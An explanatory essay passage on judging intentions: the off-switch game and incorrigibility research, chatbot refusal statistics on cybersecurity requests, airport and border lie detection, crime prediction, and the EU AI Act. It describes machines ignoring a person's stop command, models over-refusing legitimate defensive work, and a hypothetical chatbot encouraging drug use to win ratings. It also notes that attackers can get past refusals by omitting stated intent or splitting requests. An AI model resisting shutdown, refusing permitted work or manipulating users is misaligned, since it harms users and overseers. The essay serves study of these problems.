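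The two approaches lead to the same behaviour in most ordinary cases, and both resemble the decision rule. Because stopping to ask can waste a lot of time during a long task, Anthropic suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse, which lowers C. Anthropic says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action, when C is high.

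The main difference between the two documents is how much the model has to infer. A model that considers someone's deeper goals and wellbeing can help more, but it can also make more mistakes about what they want, because behaviour alone cannot establish that. OpenAI's greater emphasis on instructions reduces that risk, but a model that follows instructions too narrowly may do what a user asked without solving her problem. Both documents describe what the companies want from their models, so they are not evidence of how reliably the models do it.

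### Why an unsure machine might accept correction

A person may also try to stop the machine without being asked, and a machine pursuing a goal might have a reason to ignore her. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that uncertainty about what she wants gives the machine a reason to let her stop it.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they describe a person and a machine that both do better when the person gets what she wants, but only she knows what that is. The machine therefore benefits from learning from her behaviour. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), they apply this to a machine that can act immediately, switch itself off or wait for the person to decide whether to let it act. Let U be the value of the action to her. If she knows U and stops the machine exactly when U is negative, then

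E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of leaving the decision to her, and the right side is the highest expected value the machine can get by deciding for itself. Deferring is never worse, because she prevents harmful actions and allows good ones.

Suppose the household robot estimates a 90% chance that its plan is worth 1 to the woman and a 10% chance that it is worth −4. The expected value of acting without letting her intervene is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Letting her switch the robot off raises this to 0.9, because she will stop the plan if it is bad for her, and the robot benefits from her judgment without having to ask a question.

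People also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.64, which is still better than acting. The robot should stop deferring only if her error rate exceeds about 31%. But if it is 99% sure that its plan is good, that limit falls to about 4%. If it is completely sure, it gains nothing by deferring, and any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to ignore her.

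### When the machine's model of the person is wrong

The argument therefore depends on the robot being unsure when it should be. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its plan is good, but its plans are good only 60% of the time, and the woman makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 0.95 and deferring 0.89, so it ignores her. In fact, acting is worth −1.0 and deferring 0.38.

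Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot with a correct model of an imperfect person can serve her better by sometimes disobeying. If she asks for the wrong medicine, for example, a robot that understands her illness could refuse to fetch it. But this advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. If she refuses a medicine because of its side effects, a robot that doesn't take side effects into account would see her refusal as an error.

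*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that a machine can be uncertain and still have no reason to stop. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the woman wants her tea now or in five minutes, but its programmers left out the possibility that the cup is too hot to carry safely. Bringing the tea is good in every case its model includes, so when she shouts "Stop", the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake. Her command contains the information the robot needs, but its model has no way to use it. As in the missing cupboard example, the model omits the true explanation, but here the person is also telling the robot that it is wrong.

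One response is to have the machine consider more features that might matter to the person. Milli and colleagues found that including irrelevant features did much less damage than leaving out a relevant one. They also suggest having a robot obey at first while it records how often it would otherwise have disobeyed. A robot with little experience of someone should rarely calculate that disobeying her would serve her better, so frequent disagreement early on is a sign that its model is wrong. These measures should help, but programmers can't list every possibility, and a mistake may go unnoticed until an unusual situation arises.

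Carey suggests making shutdown depend on fewer assumptions. A small, carefully checked part of the system could carry out the shutdown command regardless of what the rest of the system calculated about the person's wishes. That would protect against errors in the model of the person, though the machine might still have a reason to stop anyone from giving the command. In its constitution, Anthropic similarly tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning.

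The drawback of this approach is that the machine will sometimes obey a mistaken order. In the first example, if the woman made the wrong decision 40% of the time, deferring to her would be worth 0.38, which is 0.12 less than acting. In the second, the overconfident robot lost 1.38 by ignoring someone who was right 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the reason they favour obedience applies more widely. Being stopped usually loses only the benefit of one action, while a harmful action can do much more damage. The case is weaker when stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for a car halfway across a railway line.

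## Screening people for harmful intentions, and the law

Suppose a security service screens a million people, of whom 100 intend to do harm. Its test correctly classifies 99% of those who intend harm and 99% of those who don't. It flags 99 of the 100 who intend harm and 9,999 of the other 999,900, so only about 1% of the people it flags intend harm.

The test's accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 99%, so the problem is visible only in its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0.10. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate.

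The problem comes from the base rate, which is the share of the people screened who intend harm. The probability that a flagged person intends harm is

P(harm | alarm) = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the base rate, t is the share of harmful people the test flags, and f is the share of harmless people it flags. In the table, t is always 99% and f is always 1%.

| People per million who intend harm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
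|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

The same test is therefore far more useful on a small group of people investigators already have good reason to suspect than on everyone passing through an airport.

A second test also helps, but much less if it wrongly flags many of the same people as the first. If the service gives the 10,098 flagged people another test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, it will flag 98 of the 99 harmful people again but only 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. About half of the remaining alarms will then be correct. But if 5,000 of the harmless people set off both tests because they are nervous about flying, more than 5,000 false alarms will remain, and only about 2% of the alarms will be correct.

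The service can also respond more mildly. If 1% of alarms are correct, acting on every alarm means treating about 100 harmless people as suspects for each harmful person stopped. This is worthwhile only if stopping that person does more good than the false alarms do harm. A brief bag search may be justified on this basis if the danger is a bomb, but detention is much harder to justify.

### Requests to a chatbot

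A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests has to distinguish harmful users from harmless ones, usually from their words alone. In computer security, both groups often need the same information. For example, a defender who finds malicious software on a server may ask how it survives a restart in order to remove it, while an attacker may ask the same question in order to copy the technique.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help cybersecurity defenders, using 2,390 requests from a competition in which students protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, if answers too vague to be useful count as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about removing weaknesses from a system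 but none of those about reading its logs.

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They were probably responding to more than single words, though, because a classifier that used the meaning of the whole request predicted refusals better (AUC 0.83) than one that used only alarming words and claims of authorisation (AUC 0.57). Campbell and colleagues infer that the models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones, without working out what the user intends.

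Students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%), but they may have claimed authorisation mainly when their requests sounded dangerous. When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may have come from asking again, since a model can give different answers to the same request. Half of the requests with both alarming words and a claim of authorisation were refused, but the published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests.

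A model has good reason to give little weight to a claim of authorisation, because an attacker can make the same claim. If attackers and defenders are equally likely to make it, it provides no evidence either way. An admission of harmful intent is stronger evidence, because few harmless users would make one. This may explain an example in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026). Three leading models refused a request to copy files that might contain passwords and then delete the activity logs when the request opened with a malicious purpose, but they complied with a request for the same actions that opened differently.

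The models were right to refuse the first version, but an attacker would only have to leave out the admission. Linder and colleagues therefore propose judging a request by its technical content:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how harmful that attack could be
- how much expertise the model would supply
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users make such requests

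Scanning a company's code for weaknesses contributes little to an attack, but writing a program to exploit them contributes much more. If the model also found targets and ran the program against them at the user's request, it would be carrying out nearly the whole attack.

This approach still depends partly on who is likely to be asking, because the last item on the list helps estimate the base rate. It also relies on experts' judgements, and an attacker can evade it by splitting an attack into small requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues recommend combining the approach with controls that examine many requests together.

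Newer models wrongly refuse far fewer requests in their developers' tests. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests and refused 0.08% of harmless ones. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of a later Anthropic document, gives the corresponding rates as 99.27% and 0.71% for Opus 4.6, and 97.84% and 0.06% for Mythos Preview. The table applies the later rates to a million requests, assuming that 1,000 are harmful and that every harmless response to a harmful request is a refusal.

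| Model | Harmful requests it fails to stop | Harmless requests it refuses | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 7 | 7,093 | 12% |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 599 | 62% |

Opus 4.6 stops 15 more harmful requests but refuses about 6,500 more harmless ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm the 15 requests could cause. Most of Mythos Preview's extra failures in the test concerned illegal drugs, and a developer might accept those more readily than failures involving biological weapons. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in June 2026 when it tested Sonnet 5 on coding tasks related to computer security. The model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of wrongful refusal among recent models.

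These rates depend heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models with spoken requests that sound alarming but are harmless. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background. Three of the models averaged below 50 on a scale that rewards both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

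Models can also miss harmful intentions. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models could spot a team member who was working against the team. The models tended to judge members harmless, especially if the models were small or had only a short period of behaviour to go on. Extra training on a modest amount of data helped, and raising the alarm only after three suspicious rounds reduced false alarms. Waiting for repeated evidence works much like a second check, but it also gives an adversary more time to do damage.

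A wrongful refusal usually does less harm than a wrongful arrest. The user can reword the request or look elsewhere, though someone defending a system during an attack may not have time. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated defence program may be unable to reword a refused request, and could leave a system exposed without alerting anyone.

### Airports and borders

Airport officers can see a passenger's face and movements as well as hear her words, but seeing these may not help much. In 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began using a programme called SPOT across the country to find passengers who might intend harm. Officers watched for signs of stress, fear or deception and gave points for each. They searched and informally interviewed any passenger with enough points, and called the police if her behaviour became more suspicious or they found something such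 as a forged document.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the programme in *Aviation Security* (2013). By then the TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT and employed about 3,000 officers for it. At 49 airports over two years, officers gave about 61,000 passengers extra screening. They referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365.

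So 99.4% of the passengers selected were not arrested. The recorded reasons for arresting the other 0.6% included drugs, forged documents, undeclared cash, immigration status and outstanding warrants, so an arrest did not necessarily mean that the passenger had intended to attack a plane. TSA officials told the auditors that other agencies rarely informed them whether a referral involved terrorism, so the TSA had no good measure of how often the programme identified terrorists.

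The evidence behind the method was also weak. GAO reviewed four pooled analyses, covering more than 400 studies, and found that people who watch behaviour distinguish lies from the truth about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective. A small 2010 study of a similar programme abroad initially suggested that officers could pick out suspicious passengers by their behaviour. The apparent effect disappeared when those passengers were compared with others who had similar physical characteristics, and the researchers concluded that the officers had mostly been profiling people.

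The strongest evidence for SPOT came from a study that the Department of Homeland Security commissioned. The study compared 23,265 passengers whom officers selected using SPOT with 71,589 whom they were supposed to select at random, and found that SPOT identified more high-risk passengers. Auditors considered this inconclusive. Officers knew which method had selected each passenger, so they may have searched some passengers more carefully than others. At one airport, officers called out numbers that felt random instead of following the procedure. The department disagreed and maintained that the results were reliable.

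The TSA later shortened its list of signs and cut the programme's funding. In GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), auditors checked all 178 sources the TSA cited for the new list. They found valid evidence for only 8 of the 36 signs. Of the sources, 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and similar items with no original research.

The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a project that tried to automate this kind of judgement from 2016 to 2019. It included a lie detector for travellers from outside the EU. Before their journey, travellers would answer questions from an animated police officer over video. Software would measure 38 features, such as blinking and reddening of the face, and estimate whether they were lying. A border guard would see the result and make the final decision.

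The developers tested the software on 32 people acting as honest or dishonest travellers, some of whom had packed soap powder as pretend drugs. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) reports that, for people not included in the training data, the software was right about 74% of the time for liars and 76% for truth-tellers. These averages come from only nine liars and nine truth-tellers, and accuracy for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%. When the training data included the same people, accuracy was about 95%, which suggests that the software had learned features of those individuals as well as any general signs of lying.

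*The politics of deceptive borders* then applies the averages to a border where 5% of travellers lie. Of 1,000 travellers, the software would flag about 37 of the 50 liars and 232 of the 950 honest people, so about one alarm in seven would be correct. That is still much better than choosing people at random, since 269 randomly chosen travellers would include only about 13 liars.

The best argument for such a system is that border guards have to choose some people for questioning anyway, their own judgement may be little better than chance, and extra questions do limited harm. But this argument holds only if the system is accurate, which nobody has shown outside the laboratory. An honest refugee may be far more afraid than an actor pretending to smuggle soap powder. The Intercept (2019) reported that women and people of Asian or Arabic background were underrepresented in the test, even though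 the system was meant for travellers from outside the EU.

Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, argue that the software would be justified only if it outperformed trained people. They cite a study in which trained parole officers identified lies 76.7% of the time, slightly more often than the software. But an analysis of many studies, reviewed by GAO, found no difference between trained and untrained people, so the parole officers may be unusual. Even software that did no better than a guard could be useful if the two made different mistakes, though the guard would provide an independent check only if she formed her own view before seeing the software's result.

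The developers also tried iBorderCtrl at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Those trials may have produced better evidence, but Minkin and Brandner report that the results are not public. A German member of the European Parliament went to court to obtain documents about the project. According to Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret*, the judges decided that commercial interests outweighed the public's interest in seeing them. The European Commission's reply in *Parliamentary question* (2020) described iBorderCtrl as completed research. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) found no lie or emotion detectors in regular use at EU borders.

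### Predicting who will offend

Courts and police forces sometimes use software to forecast whether someone will commit a crime. The base rate is often much higher among these people than among airport passengers, because they have already been arrested. In Broward County, Florida, about 45% of defendants in a widely studied set of records were arrested again within two years. A program that always predicted "no" would therefore be about 55% accurate.

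Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that COMPAS, a commercial program the county used, was about 65% accurate on these records. Volunteers with no legal training read short descriptions of the defendants, and their pooled answers were right 67% of the time. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well. For violent crime, which is less common, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that only 20% of the people COMPAS classified as likely to commit such a crime did so.

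Angelina Wang and her colleagues make a broader objection in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They consider systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person on the basis of the prediction. They identify seven problems that better software may not solve:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A defendant who is likely to miss a court date may need a reminder or a bus fare, not a cell.
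- The data may not measure what matters. Police records show who was arrested, which depends partly on where the police patrol.
- The people whom the system judges may differ from those in its training data.
- Some futures are hard to predict from any available data, as the Fragile Families Challenge found.
- The system may make more mistakes about some groups. ProPublica found that Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as similar white defendants to have a higher-risk label.
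- People may have no effective way to challenge a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to improve their scores without becoming any less dangerous.

Wang and her colleagues conclude that these problems undermine the usual argument for such systems, that they are accurate, fair and efficient. A modest improvement in accuracy would not resolve their objection, because it doesn't depend on the predictions being useless.

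The main reply is that judges must make these decisions anyway, and they also make mistakes. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated the use of an algorithm for bail decisions in New York City and estimated that it could have reduced the number of people in jail by up to 42% without increasing the number who missed court. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. But the simulation shows that a forecast can also be a reason to release someone. The reply is much weaker when a forecast leads police to investigate someone they would otherwise have left alone.

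### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 3(39) of the EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Bird & Bird, defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses people's biometric data to identify or infer their "emotions or intentions". The definition therefore covers a camera system that infers from a traveller's face that she intends to deceive a guard, although most people would not call an intention an emotion.

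ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* gives examples of what the definition covers, including anger, shame and amusement. Every example is an emotion, so the text provides little help in deciding what counts as an intention. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, which allows software to check whether a driver is falling asleep. It also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression or gesture. Software may therefore register that someone is frowning without falling under the definition, unless it uses the frown to infer that she is angry.

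A system can meet this definition and still be legal. Article 5 bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. EUobserver points out that the ban mentions only emotions, while the definition also includes intentions. So it is unclear whether an employer may use a camera to infer that a worker intends to resign, without inferring her emotions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* also finds the ban's scope hard to define. The ban doesn't apply to border control.

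Article 5 contains two other relevant bans. One prohibits using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person or an assessment of their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because of the word "solely", adding other evidence may take a forecast outside the ban even if the forecast still depends mostly on the profile.

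The other prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that encouraged a susceptible user's drug use to win a better rating might meet these conditions, but one that flattered her into buying a slightly worse phone probably would not.

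Many systems outside these bans are "high-risk", meaning they are legal but subject to special duties. They include lie detectors for police and border authorities, permitted emotion recognition, and many systems used in hiring. Their developers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the bans above, which have applied since February 2025.

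| Use of AI | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Inferring a worker's or pupil's emotions from face or voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring a worker's intentions from face or voice | Unclear whether the ban applies |
| Detecting lies at a border | Legal, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Predicting a crime solely from a person's profile or personality | Banned |
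| Supporting a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime | Legal, usually with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Inferring intentions from the content of a text | Outside the definition of emotion recognition |

The last row leaves out a large and growing share of the systems that infer intentions, because the definition requires biometric data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44* describes this as personal data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. The text of an email is not normally biometric data. An employer who used a camera to infer that a worker was angry would probably break the law, but this ban would not stop the employer from inferring it from her emails. Software that assesses job applicants from written answers may still be high-risk because it is used in hiring. A chatbot would not usually be high-risk just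 because it judges whether a user means harm.

The distinction is hard to defend on the evidence. The same recital attributes the Act's caution to doubts about the scientific basis of inferring emotions, including poor reliability and differences between cultures. Language models also misread people's intentions from text alone, as when they wrongly refused requests from the students in the security competition. Privacy is a better argument for the distinction, since people can choose what to write more easily than they can control their faces. But that argument is weaker for workers whose employer reads every message.

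### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on workers and job applicants. It covers mechanical or electrical devices used to judge a person's honesty, so it might well apply to software that looks for lies in a video interview. Its coverage of lie detection is clearer than that of the EU's ban because it doesn't depend on whether lying counts as an emotion, but it exempts government employers and does not protect travellers.

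Auditors and budget decisions were the main controls on airport screening. GAO asked Congress to consider the lack of scientific evidence when deciding how much to spend on behaviour detection, and lists that request as implemented through the Homeland Security appropriations act for 2015. The act came more than seven years after the TSA began using SPOT nationwide. The EU's approach could prevent such a delay, because developers will have to test a border lie detector's accuracy before authorities use it. But the AI Act places the registration of police and border systems in a non-public part of the EU's database, whereas the American auditors published the number of searches and arrests.
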